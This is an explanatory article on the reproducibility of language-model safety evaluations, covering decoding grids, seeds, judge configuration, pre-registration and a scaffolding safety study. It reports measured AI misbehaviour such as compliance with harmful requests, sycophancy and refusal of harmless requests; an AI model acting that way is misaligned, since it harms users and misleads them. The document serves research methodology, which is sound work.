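# Reproducibility of pre-registered language-model safety studies: decoding grids, provenance records and variation across seeds

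## What a language-model safety study measures and where its results vary

A language-model safety study measures how often a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, behaves in a way its developers want to prevent, such as giving usable help with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the government AI evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way "propensity evaluations", as distinct from capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs tasks. The main result is often a safety effect, meaning a difference in some safety measure between two models or conditions.

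A measured safety effect depends on many decisions and several random processes, so a team that repeats the study may get a different result. Researchers make such results checkable in four main ways. Pre-registration is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, design and analysis, made before the data exist. A decoding grid is a set of text-generation settings that researchers fix in advance, run and report in full. Repeating runs with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws, shows how much the result varies by chance. A provenance record documents how each response was produced, including the model version, prompt, settings, seed, software and time. The problems each method can fix depend on where the variation enters the study.

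### From a checkpoint to a difference in rates

Suppose a team downloads an open-weight chat model, one whose parameters (weights) are public, and fine-tunes it twice, each time training it further on a small dataset. The team trains fine-tune A on 5,000 customer-service dialogues, and fine-tune B on the same set without the dialogues in which the assistant declines a request. The team suspects that B will comply with harmful requests more often. Each fine-tune produces a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights.

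The team sends the same 400 harmful requests to both checkpoints. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of such sets at 100 to 500 prompts. Software wraps each request in a chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's, and the model generates a reply. A judge, here a second language model working from written instructions, labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance. Checkpoint A complies with 48 of the 400 requests (12%) and checkpoint B with 72 (18%), so the safety effect is 6 percentage points.

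Real studies follow the same steps on a larger scale. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models under 20 combinations of settings and seeds, and had a judge sort the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and compliance. Someone has to decide how to label a half-answer full of warnings, and that decision can change the result. In the invented study, the difference between 12% and 18% is only 24 replies, so a rule that moves twelve of B's half-answers from compliance to refusal cuts the effect to 3 points.

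### How the model's numbers become text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. Decoding is the procedure that turns logits into text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply ends.

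Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit every time, so it involves no random draw. Sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. The temperature, t, controls how strongly the draw favours the top tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the standard formula, the softmax, for the probability of token i with logit uᵢ:

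pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a hypothetical example, only three tokens could begin B's reply to one of the 400 requests: "I", which would open "I can't help with that", and "Sure" and "Here", which would suggest a more helpful reply. Their logits are 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

| Token | Logit | exp(u / 1.0) | Probability at t = 1.0 | exp(u / 0.3) | Probability at t = 0.3 |
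|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 785.8 | 96.4% |
| Sure | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | 28.0 | 3.4% |
| Here | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.3 widens the gaps between them, and the exponential then magnifies those gaps. If the first word determines how the reply continues, B, with its weights unchanged, complies with this request in about a third of draws at temperature 1.0, in fewer than 4% at 0.3, and never under greedy decoding, which always picks "I". Over a whole prompt set, it is harder to predict whether compliance will rise or fall with temperature. Larsen found the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1.0, the highest setting in the study, and suggests that higher temperatures may simply produce more replies too incoherent to count as help.

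Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and t = 1.0, "I" and "Sure" together reach 91%, so "Here" is dropped and their probabilities rise to 73.1% and 26.9%. With p = 0.9 and t = 0.3, "I" alone reaches the threshold, so sampling is greedy at this step. Because temperature and p interact, a study that reports only its temperature omits part of the procedure.

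Chat products usually sample because searching for the most probable text produces bad writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that this search made GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, fall into bland repetition, while drawing from the full distribution, with its tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens, made it incoherent. Most research on how well models withstand attacks has nonetheless used greedy decoding, which is convenient and nearly deterministic. The three-token example illustrates Beyer and colleagues' objection that a model can look safe under greedy decoding and still produce harmful text a significant fraction of the time when people use it with sampling.

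### Where the number can move

Six things can change the 6-point effect, or the two rates behind it.

- Analyst's choices: the team picks the 400 requests, writes or omits a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), and decides what to do with failed or partial replies. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on the model Llama 3.1 8B, removing the system message lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 47%.
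- Decoding settings: temperature, top-p and the maximum length of a reply change the distribution that replies come from.
- Sampling draws: with every setting fixed, a new sampling seed still gives new text and sometimes a new label. At temperature 1.0, Larsen saw the label change across five seeds for between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model.
- Hardware and software: rounding differences can alter the output of identical weights under identical settings. Commercial providers also change their systems without notice, a problem that *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) describes.
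- Training run: fine-tuning on the same data with a new training seed, which fixes such things as the order of examples, gives a different checkpoint. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for three fine-tuning recipes and found gaps of up to 2.3 percentage points in the rate of unsafe replies and up to 8 points in the refusal of harmless requests.
- Judge: a judge makes errors, and its instructions matter. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), twelve versions of the instructions to a single judge model put the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, anywhere from 13.3% to 37.5%.

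These figures come from different models and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the sources of variation by importance, but they show that swings as large as the invented 6-point effect are common. A swing matters if it affects the two conditions differently. A stricter judge that removes 3 points from both A and B leaves the difference at 6. Random variation between training runs need not cancel in this way, because A and B are separate runs.

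### Three levels of reproducibility

"Does the result reproduce?" can mean three things, and a study can pass on one and fail on another.

Recomputation tests whether the same code, run on the same stored outputs, gives the same number. Another team that runs the original script on the 800 saved replies and their labels should get exactly 12%, 18% and 6 points. A mismatch points to a bug, a missing file or an undocumented step. The archive needs to include the labels as well as the replies, because calling the judge again may produce different labels.

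Regeneration tests whether fresh outputs from the same model give the same number. The other team sends the 400 requests to the same two checkpoints again and has the new replies judged. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, treat any single run as one draw from a distribution, and count a repetition as successful when it recovers the same distribution of results. Identical text should not be expected, and a second run with 51 and 70 compliances would be unremarkable. Regeneration may be impossible for a commercial model because the provider can alter or withdraw the version the original team used.

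Transfer means that the effect holds for a newly trained or different model. To test this, the other team repeats both fine-tunes with new training seeds, or starts from another company's model. Readers usually care about this level, since "deleting refusals from the training data makes a model less safe" is a claim about a practice, not about two particular models. The invented study cannot support that claim yet. It has only one run of each recipe, so the 6 points could come from the deleted dialogues or from chance differences between the two runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that, in the original large-scale training of models, separating the effect of a training run from that of its data recipe takes two runs of one recipe, and the same logic applies to fine-tuning.

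Fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in conflicting ways, so neither term reliably identifies one of these levels. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" when the data, code and model are the same, and "reproducibility" when the same model is applied to new data. The Association for Computing Machinery distinguishes the terms by whether the second team uses the original team's materials or builds its own. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which repeats earlier studies of commercial models, finds that its own work fits neither of the association's terms, partly because the models have since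 changed. The sections below use "recomputation", "regeneration" and "transfer" because these terms specify what stays fixed and what is new.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

The analyst's choices differ from the other five sources of variation because researchers can make them with the result in view, whereas a random draw shifts the result regardless of what anyone hopes. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They include when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. The paper attributes the bias in these choices to ambiguity about which choice is right, combined with the desire for a significant result, and says that malice isn't necessary.

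If A and B do not differ, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Ten independent tests would all avoid one with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Two judges and five temperatures are enough to produce ten analyses. Because those ten would share the same 400 requests, they would not be independent, and the true figure would normally lie between 5% and 40%.

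Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of such overlap by simulating 15,000 experiments with no real effect. A researcher who tests two correlated outcome measures and then their average gets a false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The rate rose to 60.7% when the researcher could also collect more data after a non-significant first test, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions.

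Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this problem can affect even researchers who run only one analysis, though such researchers often believe it doesn't. Suppose a team reads the replies, notices that B gives many half-answers, and reasonably decides to count them as compliance before running a single test. If the half-answers had clustered in A, the team might just as reasonably have set them aside as harmless. Because the choice of test depended on the data, the 5% error rate no longer holds, even though the team ran only one test.

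Researchers can run more versions of an experiment, and run them more cheaply, with language models than with people. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that one more configuration takes seconds and costs cents, while one more human experiment takes weeks and requires paying participants. To demonstrate the effect of these choices, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers made 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, the reverse of the human pattern, to above 1.0, well beyond the typical human range of 0.3 to 0.6. The exercise deliberately combined very different questions and models,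 so results could vary much less in a narrower study. Anchoring is not a safety measure, but measuring a refusal rate involves the same kinds of choices about models, prompts and exclusions.

Shared code and outputs let anyone recompute the 6 points, but they cover only what the team chose to report. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same pipeline, from credibility, which means having reason to think that nobody tuned the pipeline until it gave that result. The evidence for credibility is what the team had planned and already tried before it saw the data.

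## Writing down the plan before the data exist

Pre-registration came to language-model research from other fields. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern form to parapsychology, where the journal editor Martin Johnson introduced it in 1974 to make experiments more rigorous. Medicine came to use it on a far larger scale. The US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, holds over half a million entries. Psychologists adopted pre-registration as doubts about their published findings grew. Vaccaro recounts a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments, in which 97% of the originals had reported significant results but only 36% of the repetitions did.

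### The debate in language research and machine learning

Natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from, was slower to adopt preregistration. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the field's main paper archive and found four papers that mentioned it. They drew up questions for researchers to answer before starting different kinds of study. They also argued for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whether its result is positive or null.

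Søgaard and colleagues set out the case for and against pre-registration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny and Socart. Socart worries that if registered papers get accepted more easily, supervisors will steer students towards hypothesis tests and away from exploratory work. An influential 2019 study found, among other things, that a multilingual model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structure, and Socart doubts that anyone could have named structural similarity as a factor in advance. Zeny replies that exploratory studies need not be registered, and would welcome a shift towards hypothesis tests anyway. Vaccaro likewise answers that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and then confirm them in a registered follow-up. Vaccaro's answer does not address Socart's concern about what journals and employers will reward.

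Registration also needs a clear starting point, which Søgaard and colleagues find hard to identify in NLP. Clinical researchers register a trial before they assign the first patient to a treatment. Few NLP papers introduce new datasets, as Socart points out, so most researchers start from data that already exist. This is less of a problem for a safety study of a language model, because the data are the model's replies. The 400 harmful requests may be years old, but nobody knows how checkpoints A and B will answer them until someone runs the models.

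*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a template for researchers who build models to forecast outcomes. They register the problem before training anything and register again before opening the test data. Before the first registration, they may check for missing values or the range of a variable, but not how any variable relates to the outcome. An earlier study of social media shows why the first registration matters. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tries both framings during training can publish the more flattering one without misusing the test set. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try the template on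 an exercise, and concluded that several might have produced biased estimates without it.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the broadest proposal for AI evaluations. Its protocol has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. The team registers at the end of the third phase and files a final report at the end of the sixth, explaining every departure from the plan. It can make the registration public or share it only with a review board or a trusted third party. Carro and colleagues advise against the protocol for very rushed evaluations, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They recommend it most where other people will treat the result as evidence, as in an audit.

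### What a registration fixes

Vaccaro's template covers the choices specific to language models. For a commercial model, researchers give the date of access and the exact version string, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For an open-weight model, they give the hash of the checkpoint and any compression of its weights. They copy every prompt word for word, because small changes in formatting can change the model's behaviour. Here is a short registration for the invented comparison of A and B.

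| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | B complies with more of the harmful requests than A does. |
| Models | Fine-tunes A and B, one training run each with training seed 11; hashes of both weight files attached. |
| Prompts | The 400 requests in the attached file; no system prompt; the base model's standard chat template. |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, at most 512 tokens per reply. |
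| Sampling seed | 2041 for both models, one reply per request. |
| Exclusions | Rerun an empty or garbled reply once with seed 2042. If it fails again, drop the request for both models. If more than 20 requests drop out, stop and report a failed run. |
| Judge | One named model version, greedy decoding, instructions attached. A half-answer with usable steps counts as compliance. |
| Primary measure | B's compliance rate minus A's, in percentage points. |
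| Test | Exact McNemar test, two-sided, at the 5% level; 90% interval for the difference. |
| Reading the result | Significant and positive: B complied more. Significant and negative: the hypothesis was wrong. Interval wholly between −2 and 2 points: equivalent. Significant and equivalent: a real difference too small to matter. None of these: inconclusive. Any claim covers these two checkpoints only. |
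| Pilot history | Three versions of the judge's instructions, tried on 60 other requests with replies from the base model. No replies from A or B exist yet. |

The McNemar test suits a design where both models answer the same requests. It sets aside every request on which A and B behaved alike and checks whether the rest split evenly. Suppose B alone complied with 40 requests and A alone with 16. The gap of 24 is the 6-point effect, and 56 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about twice in a thousand tries. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning in language models, registered the same test. It also divided the 5% threshold by 15, to about 0.3%, to allow for multiple comparisons. A team that chooses its correction after seeing its p-values can pick whichever version keeps its preferred result significant.

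Without the exclusion rule, a researcher can retry or discard awkward replies until the rate looks right. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds a rule for abandoning a whole model and moving to the next eligible one if its share of invalid replies exceeds a set limit. The plan also needs a rule for disagreement between judges. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used two judges from different companies and registered a 25% threshold for disagreement. Above that threshold, a person reviewed every disputed case before Zhang released the results. Zhang's software also stopped if the model name returned with a reply differed from the registered one.

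Plans often leave out the rule for interpreting the result. Without one, a team can call a 3-point difference alarming or reassuring, depending on what it hoped to find. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, tested world models, which predict how a scene or game will change after an action. Before one test on three Atari games, they wrote down what they would conclude from each main outcome, including a weaker claim they would make if their proposed statistical repair failed. They also gave five of their predictions probabilities, which ranged from 60% to 95%.

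The last row of the specimen addresses the objection that pilots blur the line between exploring and confirming. Vaccaro writes that a team that tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but it may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected pattern, so readers need to know about the other fourteen. If the design depends on pilot results, the team can register that dependence, for example as a rule that pilot accuracy below 20% leads to a longer context. A cleaner approach is to build a pilot that cannot reveal the study's result. Xu and colleagues ran their whole pipeline only on cases where the actions had no effect. On pilot cases with real effects, they computed predictions and variances but none of the test statistics. In the specimen, the team tunes its judge on other requests and on the base model, so it learns whether the judge works without learning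 how A and B compare.

### Setting the margin for "no difference"

Many safety claims are claims of no difference, for example that a fine-tune leaves refusals intact. A non-significant test cannot support such a claim, since a study with only ten prompts would nearly always produce one. In equivalence testing, the team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as negligible, and then has to show that the true difference lies within it.

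Teams usually test for equivalence with two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, the null hypothesis is that the true difference is −2 or lower in one test, and 2 or higher in the other. If the team rejects both at the 5% level, it may claim equivalence. This gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

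If a study finds a difference of 0.5 percentage points with a 90% interval from −0.6 to 1.6, the result supports equivalence under a margin of 2 points, because both ends of the interval lie within the margin. The same result would not support equivalence under a margin of 1 point, because 1.6 lies outside it. A team that has already seen the interval can therefore choose a margin that gives the verdict it wants. Recording the margin with a time stamp before collecting data prevents this. The team still needs to justify the margin by its consequences. An increase of 2 points means 20,000 more harmful replies per million harmful requests, which some developers would not call negligible.

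A result can pass both a significance test and an equivalence test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered an equivalence margin of 2 points and found effects of −0.8 points that passed both tests, so the specimen includes a line for this case.

As drafted, however, the specimen can hardly ever produce the verdict "equivalent". If A and B disagree on 56 of the 400 requests, the 90% interval extends about 3 points either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit between −2 and 2 even if the estimate is zero. Narrowing it to 1.1 points either side, as in the example above, would take about 3,100 requests at the same rate of disagreement. Carro and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a reason to plan early, since a team that finds it before collecting data can still enlarge the prompt set or drop the equivalence claim.

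### Locking the plan

A plan in a file on the researcher's laptop doesn't prove that the plan came before the data, because the researcher can edit it later. Each common way of locking the plan rules out only some kinds of tampering.

The Open Science Framework (OSF), a free public registry, sets the timestamp on each registration. *TypedCSIP* (2026), a study of software that detects conflicts between Chinese laws, explains that revising a registration on OSF creates a new record and leaves the old one in place. Readers can therefore be sure that the registered text existed on that date, but the record does not show whether the data also existed by then or whether the team filed other plans. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing prevents a fraudulent researcher from filing several registrations or registering a finished study.

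Private registration makes it easier to hide unused plans, though it can also legitimately protect ideas from competitors. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) registered one of its studies on 3 November 2026 under an embargo lasting until July 2027 or until the paper was posted, whichever came first. An embargo with an end date eventually makes an unused plan public, unlike a service that lets researchers keep plans private indefinitely.

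Many teams instead rely on a tagged commit, which is a saved state of a code repository with a fixed name attached. Git, the usual software, takes the date from the researcher's own computer, so anyone can backdate a commit by changing the clock. A private repository can also hold several rival plans, and its owner can rewrite its history. An outside copy fixes much of this. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), an experiment on how trained networks generalise, the researchers had Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, take snapshots of the protocol before they generated any seeds. Xu and colleagues put the identifier of their frozen commit in the OSF registration. Because that identifier is a hash of the commit's contents, this dates the code as firmly as the registry dates the plan.

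Zhang added an automatic check. The plan's header contains a SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint of the plan's content. At every commit, software recomputes the hash and blocks the commit if it doesn't match the header. Zhang says this makes silent drift in the criteria "impossible rather than merely discouraged". That is true for accidents and casual edits, but someone who controls the repository can change the text and the hash together, and the change stays visible only as long as the repository's history is kept. Establishing the plan's date still depends on a copy held by someone else.

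Teams may depart from a locked plan, but they handle departures differently. Zhang's rule is to publish a new version with its own tag and hash and leave the old one in place. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, any recorded deviation downgrades every claim to "descriptive only", and one deviation triggered this downgrade. That rule is hard to abuse, but it treats trivial and serious faults alike, which gives researchers a reason not to record small ones. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, the researchers planned not to look at outcomes until all sixty training runs had finished, but the software evaluated each run as it ended. They had therefore seen outcomes before they corrected a denominator in the study's manifest. They disclosed the order of events, so readers can judge how much this weakened the pre-registration.

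### Seeds from a public beacon

Nothing in the specimen shows that the team did not try seeds 2000 to 2040 first and register the one that gave the largest gap. Auditors had already solved a similar problem. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme from the US standards agency NIST, which runs a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. The auditor publishes a statement S, waits for a later beacon value R, and computes

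seed = Hash(S ‖ R)

where ‖ means joining the two together. Nobody can know the seed before R appears, and changing a word of S afterwards would change the seed.

Xu and colleagues used this idea in their Atari study. Their protocol named drand, a public beacon with a new round every 30 seconds, and specified the first round scheduled at least two minutes after the start of the minute in which OSF recorded the registration. OSF recorded it at 06:27:24 UTC on 6 November 2026, so the seeds depended on the 06:29:00 round. The team hashed that round's value together with the hash of the protocol, derived every confirmatory seed from the result, and started the run at 06:32:52. Two of the software's integrity checks later halted the run, one because of a logging bug and the other because a rounding tolerance was too tight. Each time, the team posted an explanation on OSF before resuming with the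 same seeds, and all 84 units it had already completed were identical when it generated them again.

The method also works for language models. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) compares formats for giving a model a theory to turn into code. The researchers sealed their plan at 17:33 UTC on 7 August 2026. In the seal, they named a NIST beacon value due at 19:28, which then determined the random assignment.

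*TypedCSIP* took its eighteen main training seeds from the hash of an earlier registration. Anyone can rerun the calculation and get the same seeds, which the paper says rules out choosing them after the fact. But this gives weaker protection than a randomness beacon, because the researchers already had the hash while they were writing the new plan. They could have computed the seeds, tried them, and adjusted the plan before registering it.

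Using a beacon to choose seeds has limits too. A team can file three registrations, get three sets of seeds and report only the best result. The method also protects only against lucky draws. If B really complies far more often than A, almost any seed will show it, so a team that has already run other seeds knows what result to expect from the beacon's seeds.

### Experiments run first and registered afterwards

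That last weakness is part of a more general objection, which Socart also raises, that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. With language models they can do so in an afternoon. The economist John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, because the low cost removes a limit on such searching. Vaccaro also points to meta-analyses, which combine existing studies. Anyone can rerun them at almost no cost, yet registries for them are widely endorsed.

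The argument shows that registration is needed but not that it works. Vaccaro's template has researchers attest that data collection has not begun, which makes a false statement riskier but does not prevent one. Carro and colleagues rely on feedback. If a review board or auditor can demand even minor changes to the plan, results the researchers already have may no longer fit it. Researchers who have seen only some of the results can disclose that when they register. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* was registered after the researchers had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks. They disclosed this in the registration, so readers can give those two results less weight.

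The strongest protection is to register before the thing under test exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* applies this to models that no company has yet released. The invented team could register before either fine-tune and take its training seeds from a beacon. Checkpoints A and B then could not exist when the team registered, although it might already have trained another pair and seen how that pair behaved.

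## What registration has changed in published safety results

The specimen plan for checkpoints A and B is tidy because it has never been carried out. In real studies, researchers add a model, discover that some test items measure the wrong thing, or write the plan after seeing a first result. Three published safety studies include enough detail to compare what the researchers planned with what they reported.

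### Four configurations and a two-point margin

Companies often run a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, gives the model tools or makes it check its own work. Safety benchmarks usually test the model without one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras measured how much this omission matters by giving six models the same 2,617 test cases in four configurations.

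- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it once.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each one separately and combines the answers.

The cases came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, which the study combined into one, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks.

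Before collecting data, Gringras registered hypotheses about the average effect of each scaffold, differences between models and between benchmarks, and a steady decline in safety as scaffolds become more complex. The registration also set the equivalence margin at 2 points, which Gringras judged the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The October 2026 version of the paper gives these results.

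| Configuration | Safe answers | Difference from direct use | 95% interval | Verdict at ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | Equivalent |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | Equivalent |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | Less safe |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Whether the other two scaffolds count as equivalent depends on the margin. Neither would have at a margin of 1 point, but the registration ruled out changing the margin afterwards.

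Even with registration, the average score was uninformative. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1, changes that largely cancel out. ReAct lost 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. On single benchmarks, only four of the eight comparisons for these two scaffolds fell within the 2-point equivalence margin. The finding of equivalence therefore applies to this mix of benchmarks and is a poor guide for a company that cares mainly about bias.

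Several of Gringras's predictions failed. Gringras had expected no scaffold to affect TruthfulQA, but map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points. Safety was also expected to decline steadily with complexity, but it barely changed across the first three configurations and then dropped. Gringras lists the failed predictions in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the early version of the study, and writes that registration prevented "quietly rearranging" them afterwards. This is probably the clearest benefit of registration here, because without a dated prediction the TruthfulQA result could easily have been presented as the original hypothesis.

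The failure also led to the study's most useful exploratory finding. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it wrote the sub-questions. Gringras reran 200 cases on five models with the options restored. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety for four models and none of it for Llama 4, so some of the measured harm came from the missing options. The registered plan did not cover this problem, but it did not prevent Gringras from finding it.

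### Nine entries in a deviation log

The October version lists nine points where the study departed, or had earlier appeared to depart, from its registration. Two of these points and a change that the paper reports outside the log affect how to interpret the results.

The change outside the log concerns the sycophancy test. Early data collection used 500 items labeled "sycophancy" that actually tested factual knowledge about AI systems. Gringras replaced them with items in which a user states an opinion, registered the new items in an addendum, and kept the old ones as a control unrelated to safety. The replacement was clearly right, but the study's most striking contrast between models comes from the new items. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 did so 18.8 points more often. Registration protects that result less than it would a result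 from the original plan. It also protects the control less, because the old items became a control only after some of their data existed.

The log records that Gringras added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, to the five registered ones before unblinding the results. Averaging the published effects for the original five, weighted by their number of responses, gives about −7.5 points for map-reduce and about −0.25 points for each of the other two scaffolds. The main result, for map-reduce, therefore doesn't depend on the added model, but Mistral Large 2 accounts for most of the 0.8-point effects published for the other two.

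According to the log, Gringras also changed the statistical model. The registration specified a mixed model, which estimates a separate baseline for each test case. Gringras instead used a logistic regression whose standard errors allow for the same case appearing many times. Both are reasonable, but the paper has no matching fit of the registered model, so readers cannot see what the planned analysis would have shown. An effect of 7.3 points would almost certainly have remained significant. It is less certain that the ReAct and multi-agent effects would have, because their corrected p-values were 0.017 and they lose significance when Claude Opus 4.6 is left out.

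Other entries are more mundane. A configuration error capped every reply at 1,024 tokens, although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolded runs. The main analysis also used only the short versions of the prompts, a restriction the registration had not specified.

### Running many defensible analyses at once

A registered analysis is only one of several that a competent researcher might have chosen. A specification curve shows how much the choice matters. To make one, the researcher lists the defensible options at each step, runs the analysis for every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. If nearly all the estimates agree, the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of analysis.

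Gringras's main curve has 18 analyses, from three choices:

3 sets of benchmarks × 3 sets of models × 2 treatments of unreadable answers = 18

There are three benchmark sets: all four benchmarks, all except sycophancy, and all except XSTest and OR-Bench. There are also three model sets: all six models, all except Opus, and all except DeepSeek. An unreadable answer either counts as unsafe or is excluded.

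The estimates in the curve are odds ratios. The odds of a safe answer are the number of safe answers divided by the number of unsafe ones, so 75.9% safe means odds of 3.15 and 68.6% means odds of 2.18. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or 0.69, and a value below 1 means the scaffold made safe answers less likely. The main estimate, which adjusts for model and benchmark, is 0.64. The map-reduce estimate ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the 18 analyses and was significant in all of them.

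A second, exploratory curve varies nine choices in 384 analyses of five models. Map-reduce appears in 256 analyses and lowered safety in 249, significantly in 233. The effect of the multi-agent scaffold was much less stable. It significantly improved safety in 74.2% of analyses but slightly reduced it in the main analysis. The sign of this effect depends on the analyst's choices, which is a good reason to ignore its p-value.

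The curves cover a narrower range of analyses than planned. The registration listed 29 analytic choices and expected between 1,000 and 2,000 analyses. The percentages are not probabilities, because the analyses all reuse the same responses and were not sampled from a population of possible analyses.

A more basic limitation is that the specification curve doesn't show an error shared by every analysis. While testing commercial scaffolding software, Gringras used a program that took a standalone capital letter in each reply as the chosen option. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the program recorded the answer as "I". Fixing this bug reduced the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras found it by reading raw replies alongside their scores, and neither the registration nor the specification curve would have revealed it.

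### What changed between February and October

Gringras released a version of the paper in February 2026 and substantially revised it for the October version. The differences between the two show how much a study can change even when its plan is fixed.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Map-reduce effect | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |
| ReAct effect | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
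| Multi-agent effect | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.8 points, significant |
| Gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores on BBQ | about 16 points | 4.8 points |
| Prediction about sycophancy | Disconfirmed | Confirmed |
| Reliability coefficient G | 0.000 (interval 0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (interval 0.000 to 0.879) |

The October version excludes 2,696 responses, including 2,000 sycophancy answers from the wrong version of Google's Gemini and another 625 that were empty. The map-reduce effect did not change after these exclusions, which makes it the best-supported result in the study.

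G measures whether an overall safety score would rank models reliably. It compares stable differences between models with the error that comes from testing them on one particular set of benchmarks and scaffolds:

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(error))

V stands for variance. A G of 1 would mean that new benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models the same way, while a G of 0 would mean that the ranking reflects only the choice of tests. In October, the estimated variance between models was 0.00069, a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. A G of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points, so the tests added more variation than the models did.

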